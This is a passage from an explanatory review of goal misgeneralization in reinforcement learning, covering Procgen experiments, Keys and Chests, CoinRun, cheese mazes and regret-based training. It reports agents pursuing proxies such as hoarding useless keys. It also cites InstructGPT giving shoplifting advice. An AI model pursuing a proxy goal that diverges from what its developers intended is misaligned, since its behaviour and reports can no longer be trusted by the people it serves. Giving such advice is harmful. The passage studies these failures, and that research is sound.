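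Suppose a training set of 200 levels includes ten in which a key is useless because there is no chest to open. A network could learn from these levels to check for a chest, but it could also memorize their backgrounds and assign the key no value there. The key's value would then depend on the wrong context, and the key would regain its usual value on a new level with an unfamiliar background and no chest. With thousands of such levels, memorizing them all would take far more capacity than checking for a chest. The number of levels can therefore matter a great deal once training includes levels with a key but no chest, and a very wide network might need more of them because it has more room to memorize.

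Raileanu and Fergus addressed the problem by giving the policy and the value function separate networks. They also trained the policy network to predict an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the agent would normally do. The advantage depends less on how much of the level is left than the value does. With PPO's score set to 100, their first version scored 131 on the training levels and 162 on unseen ones. But its value network still tracked the number of remaining steps almost linearly, so its value estimates still relied on facts about particular levels even though the agent played new levels much better.

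Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured this division in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. The actor is the part of the agent that chooses actions, and the critic is the part that estimates value. Compared with a shared network on Procgen, the features of a separate critic carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and those of a separate actor carried 20% less. They also proved a limit on the generalization gap,

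gap ≤ √(2D² · I / |L|),

where |L| is the number of training levels, I is the information that the actor's features carry about the identity of the level, and no state's value exceeds D/2 in size. Even features that identify every level perfectly carry no more than ln |L| of information. In a game whose only reward is 10 for finishing, D is 20, so the gap is at most about 4.6 points with 200 levels and 0.9 with 10,000.

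The formula doesn't include the critic's information, so an agent can have a small gap in its scores even if its critic stores a lot of information about particular levels. The limit also covers only new levels from the same distribution, so it doesn't apply when the distribution changes and useless keys become common.

### Not knowing which level one is in

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives another reason why agents fail on new levels. It uses the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. It learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so the map is the better choice there. In a new zoo it may misread the map. If the map leads it to the otters less than 95% of the time, it would do better to look through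 the windows, but nothing in training rewarded it for doing so.

In every training zoo, going straight to the enclosure that the map seemed to indicate was worth nearly the full reward. The robot carries this estimate over to new zoos, where the same step is less reliable. The value has therefore spread outside its proper context, which is hard to recognize because it depends on whether the robot has learned to read the particular map. No object in the picture marks this context in the way that an open chest marks a key as useless. Training has also produced the opposite error by teaching the robot to undervalue looking through the windows, which is a useful means.

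Ghosh and colleagues formalize the agent's uncertainty about its environment as an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). Each episode takes place in an environment chosen at random from those consistent with everything the agent saw in training, and the agent isn't told which. If the probabilities assigned to these environments are right, the agent's average score in this problem equals its expected score at test time. A policy that is optimal for a fully known environment can do arbitrarily badly in an epistemic POMDP.

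An experiment with pictures of clothing demonstrated the failure. The agent has to name the item, losing a point for each wrong guess, and keeps guessing until it is right. A standard agent learned to give one fixed answer per picture, which worked perfectly on the training pictures. When it was wrong about a new picture, it repeated the same answer indefinitely. Suppose the agent should assign one label a probability of 80% and another 20%. If it tries the likelier label first and then the other, it loses 0.2 points on average. An agent with no memory does best by guessing at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, here two thirds and one third, and loses 0.8 points on average. If it always gives the likelier label, its average loss is infinite, because it never stops guessing in the 20% of cases where that label is wrong.

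To approximate this kind of caution in Procgen, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on different random selections from the same 200 levels. They penalized the policies for disagreeing and combined them so that any action one of them favoured could still be chosen. The combined policy beat PPO on unseen levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below the untrained agent's, and the combined policy avoided this. They argue that better features alone cannot fully solve the problem, and extra width mostly improves features.

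A bad score on new levels doesn't prove that an agent has learned misplaced value. An agent that keeps walking into a wall in Heist may have put a reasonable value on the keys but misjudged the maze.

### Scaling since then

More recent work has shown that a network's shape can matter as much as its size. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) found in *Impoola* that a single layer holds 84% of the IMPALA network's weights. This layer receives every channel's response at every position in the picture, so it needs separate weights for a pattern in the top left corner and the same pattern in the bottom right. They instead gave the layer each channel's average response over the whole picture. They tested both designs at several widths on all 16 games, with 200 training levels per game. The largest averaged network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest IMPALA network, with 35%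 fewer parameters.

Averaging may well suit conditions such as "a chest remains". If one channel responds to closed chests, its average is above zero whenever a closed chest is anywhere in view, so the next layer doesn't have to relearn the condition for each position. In terms of the formula u/(u + g), this might make gated features easier to build. But it would do the same for "key in view", and the experiments measured scores, so they don't show which effect is larger.

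*Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar improvement for Rainbow, a method that chooses actions directly from value estimates. It also cites several studies in which enlarging a reinforcement-learning network made performance substantially worse because training became unstable. Larger networks therefore do not always bring the steady gains that Cobbe and colleagues found in 2020.

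In a follow-up, *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) varied the network's width and depth and the image resolution. Most of their agents scored about 0.9 on the 200 training levels. The best score on unseen levels was 0.674, from an averaged network with four times the original channels and 112 by 112 pixel images. IMPALA's best was 0.527. Higher resolution helped most in games with small or distant objects. Heist was among the games that gained, as one would expect if width can't make up for a lock that the agent can barely see. Adding a fourth block of layers helped IMPALA benefit from the higher resolution. The best network still scored about 0.23 lower on unseen levels than on training levels.

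They also examined which pixels influenced the policy and the value estimate in StarPilot, a shooting game. As the picture became sharper, the averaged network's policy concentrated on the ship, nearby enemies and projectiles, and the share of pixels with little influence on it rose from 0.72 to 0.82. The pixels that influenced the value estimate remained spread across the screen. The researchers expected this, since value depends on the whole situation, but it is another case in which the policy changed without a matching change in the value function. A map of influential pixels also can't show whether the network values a key only when there is a lock.

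Heist scores need careful interpretation. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared PPO agents with an agent that pressed buttons at random on the same levels. The PPO agents had 200 training levels, and a solved level pays 10 points.

| Heist, average reward | Random play | Trained for 8 million steps | Trained for 25 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 3.54 | 4.42 | 6.94 |
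| Unseen levels | 3.15 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so training time may not explain all of the improvement on the training levels. On unseen levels, the agents did not measurably improve over random play. Goal misgeneralization requires an agent that remains capable in new situations, so asking what these agents pursue on unseen levels makes little sense. The results with combined policies and sharper pictures suggest that other Heist agents do better. Keshari also found that how agents choose actions can reverse a conclusion. In Miner, a digging game, agents scored 5.93 on unseen levels when they sampled actions from the policy's probabilities and 0.60 when they always took the most likely action, compared with 1.17 for random play.

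The most direct evidence about value and width comes from simulated robots. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained value networks 256 to 4,096 units wide. Wider networks had lower temporal-difference error, the mismatch that temporal-difference learning tries to reduce, on both the training data and held-out data. When each update averaged over a larger batch of examples, narrow networks fitted their training data better but often did worse on the held-out data. Wide networks could use much larger batches before this happened. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) similarly found that larger batches became useful as networks gained layers.

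Fu and colleagues explain this by interference between situations, which is worse in narrow networks. Since the estimates also serve as training targets, the interference feeds back into learning. To test this, they trained a second network only to copy the first network's targets. When the first network was narrow, the copy had high held-out errors even if it was wide. When the first network was 2,048 units wide, copies with half or a quarter of that width matched its targets quite well. The errors therefore came mainly from the targets, as the explanation predicts.

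This supports the confinement view, because it shows wide networks keeping their estimates for different situations apart. But the held-out experience came from the same distribution as the training data, so it would contain a useless key only if the training data did. The error measure is also poor at detecting the mistake of overvaluing such a key, because with a 1% discount a constant overestimate appears in the error at only a hundredth of its size, or a ten-thousandth once squared. To find the mistake, an experimenter would have to compare the estimates with the reward actually received after the last chest is open.

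## Game agents that went on valuing the means

Testing on new levels from the same generator cannot reveal whether an agent pursues keys for their own sake, so Langosco and colleagues changed the generator between training and testing. They modified several Procgen games and trained PPO agents on them, usually for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, ten times as many levels as had been enough to close the generalization gap in the standard games. They then tested the agents on levels where the intended goal and a likely proxy required different actions.

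### More keys than chests

One of these games, Keys and Chests, is a version of Heist. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. The test levels reversed that ratio, so half their keys were useless.

In the test levels, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, which earned them nothing extra and delayed their rewards. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, while chests stayed closed. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned objective as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests".

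A context-free feature that responds to any key on the screen, including one the agent already has, would explain the inventory mistake. However, keys were scarce in training, so the agent had probably rarely held many at once, and a long row of them in the corner may also have been unfamiliar.

This experiment is the closest to the key example, and it clearly shows agents pursuing a means beyond the point where it was useful. But Langosco and colleagues measured only the agents' behavior and reward. They didn't check what the value function predicted for a spare key, so the agents may just have had a habit of picking things up.

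The condition the agents missed is also harder to recognize than whether any chests are still closed. Some chests were still closed while the agents collected the spare keys, and those keys were useless only because the agents already had enough to open all of them. To recognize this, an agent has to compare the number of keys it holds with the number of closed chests.

The agents had little reason to hurry, either. They discounted future reward by 0.1% per step, so a 50-step detour for a useless key reduces the value of the chests that follow by only about 5%. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* and point out that fetching several keys at once can be worthwhile if it speeds up opening the later chests. They therefore looked at how many keys an agent was carrying, since more than three is suspicious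 in a level with three chests.

### Why the agents may have learned to collect keys

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned to collect keys because this proxy is less sparse than the intended goal of opening chests and still correlates with reward in training. An agent needs a key for each chest it opens, and early in training it will also pick up keys that it never uses. But picking up a key earns no reward, so the frequency of pickups can matter only once training has begun to credit keys for later rewards. The explanation therefore depends on value spreading back from chests to keys, and no experiment tested it.

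Another possible explanation is the ratio of keys to chests. Let K be the number of keys the agent holds or can still find, and C the number of closed chests. Ignoring discounting and time limits, the number of rewards still to come is min(K, C). Suppose a training level starts with 5 keys and 10 chests. Opening a chest lowers both numbers by one, so K stays below C and the reward to come always equals K. A value function that counted keys and ignored chests would make no errors in training. In a test level with 10 keys and 5 chests, it would predict 10 rewards when only 5 are available, and it would still predict 5 after the last chest was opened.

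A network could compute the right number in either of these ways:

min(K, C) = K − max(0, K − C) = C − max(0, C − K).

A single rectified linear unit can compute either max(0, K − C) or max(0, C − K). K − C is always negative in training, so a unit that computes max(0, K − C) outputs zero on every example, and gradient descent never adjusts it. A wider network would have more such units, but training wouldn't change them either. A unit that computes max(0, C − K) is active in training, and a network that used it would get the test levels right. But that network would have to count both chests and keys, and counting keys alone fits the training data just as well. Extra width might still make the solution that uses both counts easier to find.

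Training on levels with equal numbers of keys and chests would help separate the two explanations. Counting chests would then fit the data as well as counting keys, but agents would still pick up keys more often than they opened chests. If the agents still collected as many spare keys as before, that would support the frequency explanation.

### The moved coin

The other games test whether an agent has learned the intended goal, so they are less directly relevant to valuing the means. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10 and finishes the level. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

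They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of levels, the agents missed it far less often, and larger shares helped more. With 100,000 training levels, even 2% is 2,000 examples.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, so its score needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that cycled through moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference could easily come from the trained agent avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Keys and Chests needs a similar baseline, because an agent crossing a maze full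 of keys will pick some up by accident.

Armstrong and colleagues also tried to repair the agent with a proprietary method called ACE. The method used pictures from 50 of the new levels, without any rewards, to produce two candidate goals that both fitted the training data. One amounted to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The method required pictures from the new levels, and the better result also required a person to choose the goal, because the original training fitted both.

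Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. They drew their training levels from a pool of almost 100 million, about a thousand times as many as before. When the coin was always at the end of these levels, the agent still failed, and it scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. But when they placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere in a level. This is good evidence for the distinguishing-cases view, because a modest variety of coin positions taught the agent to look for the coin after an enormous variety of obstacles had failed to.

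### The corner and the cheese

Slightly varying the training environment isn't always enough to stop agents from relying on a proxy. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and these agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, enlarging the region in steps from size 1 to size 16. Agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

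This seems to conflict with the 2% result from CoinRun, but the amount of reward the agent loses by following the proxy may explain the difference. If the cheese is always near the corner, an agent can head for the corner first and then look for the cheese, losing only a few steps. An agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level may lose the whole reward. An agent learns more from a level that distinguishes the goal from the proxy when following the proxy there earns much less reward, so the size of the loss matters as well as the number of such levels.

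*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined the internals of one of these maze networks. It concluded that the network pursued several goals depending on the context, and that it represented them redundantly across many internal signals. Some of its channels tracked where the cheese was, but the agent often went to the corner instead, so having a feature for the right object didn't ensure that the feature controlled its behaviour.

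In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. At test time, the agents had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour influenced them more than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually had more influence than colour. Both teams used PPO and convolutional networks, so which feature agents prefer evidently depends on details such as the particular objects and how the game draws them. It would be risky to predict from either result which feature a larger network would favour.

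These agents behaved consistently enough that it is useful to describe them as having goals. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict the agent's choices between pairs of objects they had held back. They correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of cases. Langosco and colleagues also report that behaviour in their games was consistent across several training runs with different random starts. If chance determined whether an agent learned the proxy or the intended goal, some runs should have produced the intended goal, so this consistency suggests that the learning process favours these proxies.

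Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for telling a misplaced goal from incompetence. It compares how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed rule that links each observation to an action. In a simple grid, the test gave a 0.9999 probability that behaviour was goal-directed for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and about 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. The researchers constructed these paths for the check. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in a complex game.

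### What the value function had learned

Langosco and colleagues tested the value function directly in CoinRun. They collected 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin, and compared the value estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The value function was therefore wrong in both directions. Its estimate didn't rise near a coin in the middle of a level, where reward was close, but it was high at the end of a level with no coin, where there was nothing left to earn. High estimates had become associated with a place that used to accompany the reward. To find out why, the experimenters calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the estimate. The wall at the end mattered at least as much as the coin, although they caution that the coin might still have some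 influence.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The value estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had always been in training. An agent that followed its value function should have stopped there or come back. But in all 114 trials in which an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The policy had learned to move right even though the value function had learned to assign high value to the wall.

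This is possible because a trained PPO agent chooses its actions with the policy alone, and the value function only helps to train that policy. Here the policy and value function learned different proxies even though they shared most of their image-processing layers. So what an agent does with useless keys may not match how its value function rates them.

The same method would suit Keys and Chests. An experimenter could make pairs of pictures that differ only in whether the agent holds an extra key, then compare the agent's value estimates when chests outnumber keys, when it already has enough keys, and when every chest is open. If the extra key raised the estimate equally in all three situations, the value placed on keys would have spread to situations where another key is useless. Langosco and colleagues did not run this test, so their clearest evidence about how agents value a means is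 the agents' behaviour. Their clearest evidence about a value function comes from a game about an end.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

The shield game of Shah and colleagues is closer to the original question than Keys and Chests in one respect, because shields are a means that stops being useful once the monsters are gone. The agent starts on a 14-by-14 grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the shield and the monster both disappear.

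The agents that went on gathering shields were trained on short episodes of 25 steps. Other agents were trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, and in tests of 200 steps these two groups behaved almost exactly alike. When the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random would by accident.

The part of the network that processed the picture had only two sections, with 16 channels each. Even a network this small could learn that shields matter only while monsters remain, so lack of capacity cannot explain why the short-episode agents failed to learn it. The agents differed in their training experience. All of them trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time their performance had levelled off. Training somewhat longer would probably not have solved the problem, although a flat score doesn't prove that learning has finished, as the two-feature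 model showed.

The result is weaker evidence about rich environments. A network can easily detect whether monsters remain on a small grid where each kind of object has its own layer. In a game with hundreds of objects and many conditions, a network this small might well lack the capacity to represent them all.

In another of their games, an agent earned a point for each tree it chopped down, and new trees grew more slowly when few were left. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping more was always better. As it improved, it cut down nearly everything and spent a long period earning almost nothing. It then learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained and to chop when there were seven or more. This network had the same small image-processing part, and it too learned a sharp condition once its own mistakes had provided the relevant experience. In runs where trees could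 not grow back once the last one was gone, the agent never recovered, so it had no chance to benefit from the lesson.

Shah and colleagues found another case in an existing DeepMind agent that nobody had designed to fail. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training, it sometimes had a partner that always visited them in the right order, so following the partner was a good means of earning reward. When the experimenters supplied a partner that always went to the wrong sphere, the agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had enough information to notice that following no longer worked, but its training had never required it to use that information to judge its partner.

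### Needless questions from a large language model

Shah and colleagues give one example with a far larger network, Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. Every sample had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer, even though its instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known.

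Asking a question is a means of finding out a value, but here the model asked questions when there was nothing to find out. None of the samples had an expression without unknowns, so they fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask at least one question first". The model followed the second rule, despite having about 80,000 times as many parameters as the maze network. Large size evidently doesn't guarantee that a system will stop using a means when it becomes pointless.

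However, Gopher was continuing a pattern in its prompt, with its weights fixed, rather than learning from reward. The example therefore shows how a model interprets a few demonstrations and gives no evidence about a value function. Shah and colleagues tested only one size of model, so we also can't tell whether a smaller one would have asked more or fewer needless questions. Gopher dates from 2021, so its arithmetic mistakes are a poor guide to what current models do.

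Their other language-model example is weaker, and they call it only a possible case. InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative on innocent questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers. In that case the model was doing what its training encouraged, and its goal did not misgeneralize.

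### What these experiments say about size

The game agents were small. The maze network had 3.5 million parameters in 15 convolutional layers, and the experimenters varied the training levels but not the size of the network. We therefore can't conclude from the agents' failures whether larger networks would fail in the same way or do better.

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared networks of different kinds and sizes in CoinRun. After training on 100 levels, all the large image networks tested got the full score of 10 on those levels, but their scores on new levels ranged from 3.0 to 6.5. In a further test with unlimited training levels, networks with more parameters generalized better. In standard CoinRun, however, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent that has learned to run right scores as well as one that has learned to pursue the coin.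 The larger networks may therefore have become better at jumping over obstacles while pursuing the wrong goal.

No known replication from 2025 or 2026 varies network size. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how often the training levels distinguished the proxy from the goal, but used a network like the original. Brown and Young trained 298 agents through 190 different sequences of goals and distracting objects, all with the same 4.8-million-parameter network design. They list other network designs as future work.

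An experimenter could measure the effect of size by training networks of several widths on Keys and Chests, with different shares of levels in which keys outnumber chests, including none. Each combination of width and share would need several random starts. Comparing the number of spare keys an agent collects with the number it would pick up by accident would show what the policy had learned, and the matched pictures would show what the value function had learned. The original agents each took about 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor, so a study with five widths, five shares and five random starts would need 125 agents and about 3,750 hours, plus any extra time for the wider networks.

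## How often training must separate the means from the end

Abdel Sadek and colleagues did part of such a study. They used the same network throughout but varied how often the training levels separated the proxy from the intended goal in three games, including their version of Keys and Chests. They also proved two theorems about when an agent that pursues the proxy can pass for a well-trained one.

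### Regret and distinguishing levels

An agent's expected return in a level is the discounted reward it collects there on average. Its regret is the highest expected return any agent could achieve in that level minus its own. If the best possible return is 0.9 and the agent averages 0.7, its regret is 0.2. In a maze where no agent can reach the reward, every agent's regret is zero.

A level is non-distinguishing if every way of pursuing the proxy perfectly also earns the highest possible return. It is distinguishing if at least one way of pursuing the proxy perfectly falls short of that return by more than a chosen amount C. Suppose the goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the top left corner. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. When the cheese is elsewhere, an agent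 can go to the corner and stay there, earning nothing. Keys and Chests fits the definitions less neatly because picking up several keys at once sometimes saves time, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues classified its levels only by the numbers of keys and chests.

### What nearly perfect training permits

Ordinary training aims for the highest average return over a fixed mix of levels, but in practice it only gets close. Let ε be the shortfall we accept and a the share of distinguishing levels, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved (Theorem 1) that if a is no larger than ε, some policy pursues the proxy perfectly and still counts as near-optimal in training. Such a policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average shortfall in training is at most a. If a share β of levels after training are distinguishing,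 its average return falls short of the best by more than βC.

For example, suppose the best return in every level is 1, and an agent that hoards keys gets 1 in the usual levels but 0.2 in distinguishing ones. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, its average return is 0.992. A developer who accepts any average above 0.99 would accept this agent, but its return would drop to 0.2 if every later level were distinguishing.

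The size of the loss matters here too, as it seemed to with the moved coin and cheese. If pursuing the proxy costs L in a typical distinguishing level, the average loss is aL, and the agent passes whenever

a ≤ ε / L.

If the tolerance is 0.01 and hoarding lowers performance on distinguishing levels by 0.8, those levels must make up more than 1.25% of training to rule the hoarder out. If hoarding lowers performance by only 0.05, they must make up more than 20%.

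The other theorem (Theorem 2) concerns training that aims to minimize the agent's worst-case regret, which is its regret in whichever level, or mix of levels, makes it largest. Any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in every mix of levels the generator can produce. The agent sees the whole level, so one policy could in principle play every level perfectly, which makes the smallest possible worst-case regret zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε everywhere. The key-hoarder above has a worst-case regret of 0.8, so it fails this test however rare the distinguishing levels are in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return under every possible mix must nearly minimize worst-case regret.

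The guarantee limits lost reward but doesn't rule out misplaced value. If hoarding reduces reward by less than ε in every level, an agent that hoards still meets the guarantee. A value function could also badly overrate a useless key without affecting regret, provided the policy ignored the key.

### How much was enough in three games

In the experiments, a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 grid in which each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 also tested for comparison. The table shows roughly how large this share had to be for ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, to produce agents that pursued the intended goal.

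| Game | Usual level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents showed goal misgeneralization. They still did well in the usual levels, but in distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

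The published settings imply that an agent in Cheese in the Corner played about 1.6 million levels during ordinary training. With a share of 1%, the cheese was somewhere other than the corner in roughly 15,000 of them, yet the agent still learned to go to the corner. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the levels was enough, but Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller share, so the minimum may be lower.

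The reward lost by following the proxy explains some of the variation. An agent that takes the dish ends the episode without cheese, so it loses the whole reward on each distinguishing level. Hoarding keys loses less, because the discount was again only 0.1% per step and episodes lasted at most 128 steps. Delay alone can therefore reduce the reward by no more than about 12%, although an agent that runs out of time loses more. This fits the higher share needed in Keys and Chests, but it doesn't explain Cheese in the Corner, where following the proxy also loses a lot of reward.

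How often training must separate the cheese from the dish also depends on how easily the network picks up the proxy. The observation in Cheese on a Dish consists of several grids, or channels, each marking where one kind of thing is. The experimenters marked the cheese in one channel and the dish in six identical ones, to make the agent more likely to pursue the dish. When they used only one channel for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels, and adding dish channels made it much more likely to fail. Under the formula u/(u + g), six copies of the dish signal and one of the cheese signal would put six sevenths of the weight on the dish if the two were always together. The 1% figure therefore depends partly on how many channels the experimenters used for the dish.

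Longer training can lower the share of distinguishing levels needed, as expected if rare cases correct an estimate slowly. When 0.1% of levels in Cheese on a Dish were distinguishing, ordinary training gradually stopped producing agents that sought the dish instead of the cheese as it continued past 200 million steps. With smaller shares, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

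The timing of the useless keys may also matter, because Brown and Young found that reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could significantly change an agent's final preferences.

### Why a proxy can come first

The theorems establish which policies are near-optimal, and these always include policies that pursue the intended goal. They don't determine which of the near-optimal policies training will find. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) study that question in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, using a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner with no inner walls.

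They placed the cheese at random in 40% to 70% of levels and put it in the corner in the rest. In a typical run at 60%, the agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. It later headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. The changes were sudden, with long periods of stable behaviour in between. A developer who stopped training too early would have got an agent that sought the corner, even though the cheese was placed at random in most of the training levels.

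Their explanation is that learning trades regret against complexity, which they measure by a quantity called the local learning coefficient. Roughly, it is higher for a policy that requires the network's weights to be set more precisely. For an idealized Bayesian learner that has seen n episodes, they derived that a simple policy with higher regret can win until

n / ln n = (extra complexity of the better policy) / (extra regret of the simple one).

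The coefficient averaged about 126 for agents that headed for the corner and 329 for those that went to the cheese. With those figures and a regret gap of 0.1, the better policy wins after about 20,000 episodes. With a gap of 0.01 it takes about 250,000. The regret gap is aL, the share of distinguishing levels times the cost of the proxy in each, so we can solve for the share needed by the end of a run:

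a = (extra complexity / L) × (ln n / n).

No percentage carries over from one game to another, because the required percentage depends on the reward lost by following the proxy, the length of training and the complexity of the intended behaviour. The formula also forecasts poorly. For 1.6 million levels and a lost reward of 1, it gives about 0.2%, whereas ordinary training in the original Cheese in the Corner needed about 10%. The original game has walls and used a different training algorithm, and the link between the idealized learner and gradient descent is still unproved. The experiments do support the predicted order, in which training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

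Elliott and colleagues also extend the spreading view's argument about resources. They suggest that training might favor a general habit of acquiring resources, even if it earns somewhat less reward, because such a habit is simpler than a separate plan for each environment. Their experiment did not test this, since it involved a location and a piece of cheese.

### Finding and multiplying rare levels

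Distinguishing levels give high regret to an agent that pursues the proxy, so a program can find them without knowing what the proxy is. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced this approach, called regret-based environment design, in which a program keeps changing the mix of training levels to raise the agent's regret while the agent learns to lower it. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that ordinary randomized training is the special case in which every level has the same priority.

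Prioritized level replay, one of the methods Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, keeps a list of 4,096 levels. In some rounds, the program generates new levels and lets the agent play them without learning, to estimate its regret. High-regret levels replace low-regret ones on the list. In other rounds, the agent trains on levels from the list. If the agent always heads for the corner, it has high regret only in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels accumulate on the list. Once the agent learns to find the cheese, its regret in those levels falls and other levels replace them.

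Replay can only collect levels that the generator produces. The published settings imply about 3 million new levels per run in the two cheese games, so with a share of 0.00001, only about 30 would be distinguishing, less than 1% of the list. A second method, called ACCEL, also makes edited copies of levels on the list by applying 12 random changes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could turn one distinguishing level into many similar ones, but could not turn a usual level into a distinguishing one.

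All the regret-based methods learned the intended goal in Cheese in the Corner with a share of 1%, a tenth of what ordinary training needed. ACCEL did so in all three games at every share above zero when it knew the best possible return in each level. At the smallest share, the generator supplied only about 16 distinguishing levels per run in either cheese game, and the rest were edited copies. When the experimenters allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL succeeded even with a share of zero. However, when tested with the cheese in each free square of one maze, some of the successful agents still failed at certain positions.

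These results fit the distinguishing-cases view well. Every method used the same network and the same number of learning steps, and the choice of levels made the difference. The regret-based runs took about twice as long, though, because the agents also had to play levels just to measure their regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried selecting the levels where the agent scores worst. In most runs of Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the selected levels had cheese that no agent could reach, compared with 18% of the generator's usual levels. The agents learned almost nothing, even about the usual levels. Selecting levels by regret avoids this problem because an impossible level has a regret of zero.

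### When nobody knows the best score

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best achievable return. In the cheese games, a shortest-path algorithm can find it. For Keys and Chests, the experimenters' program compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level. Such calculations are rarely possible in realistic tasks, so the experimenters also tested estimating regret as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level minus its current average return there.

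In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the agent rarely got a high return by chance in levels with only three chests, so the estimate of the best return was too low. Suppose the best possible return is 2.9, but the agent always gathers all ten keys first and gets 2.5. Its best return so far is also 2.5, so its estimated regret is 0 when its true regret is 0.4. The more consistently the agent hoards keys, the harder it is to detect the mistake from its own best attempt. In levels with many chests, luck makes the agent's returns vary more, so the estimated regret is higher. Those levels fill most of the list, and ACCEL then produces more of the wrong levels.

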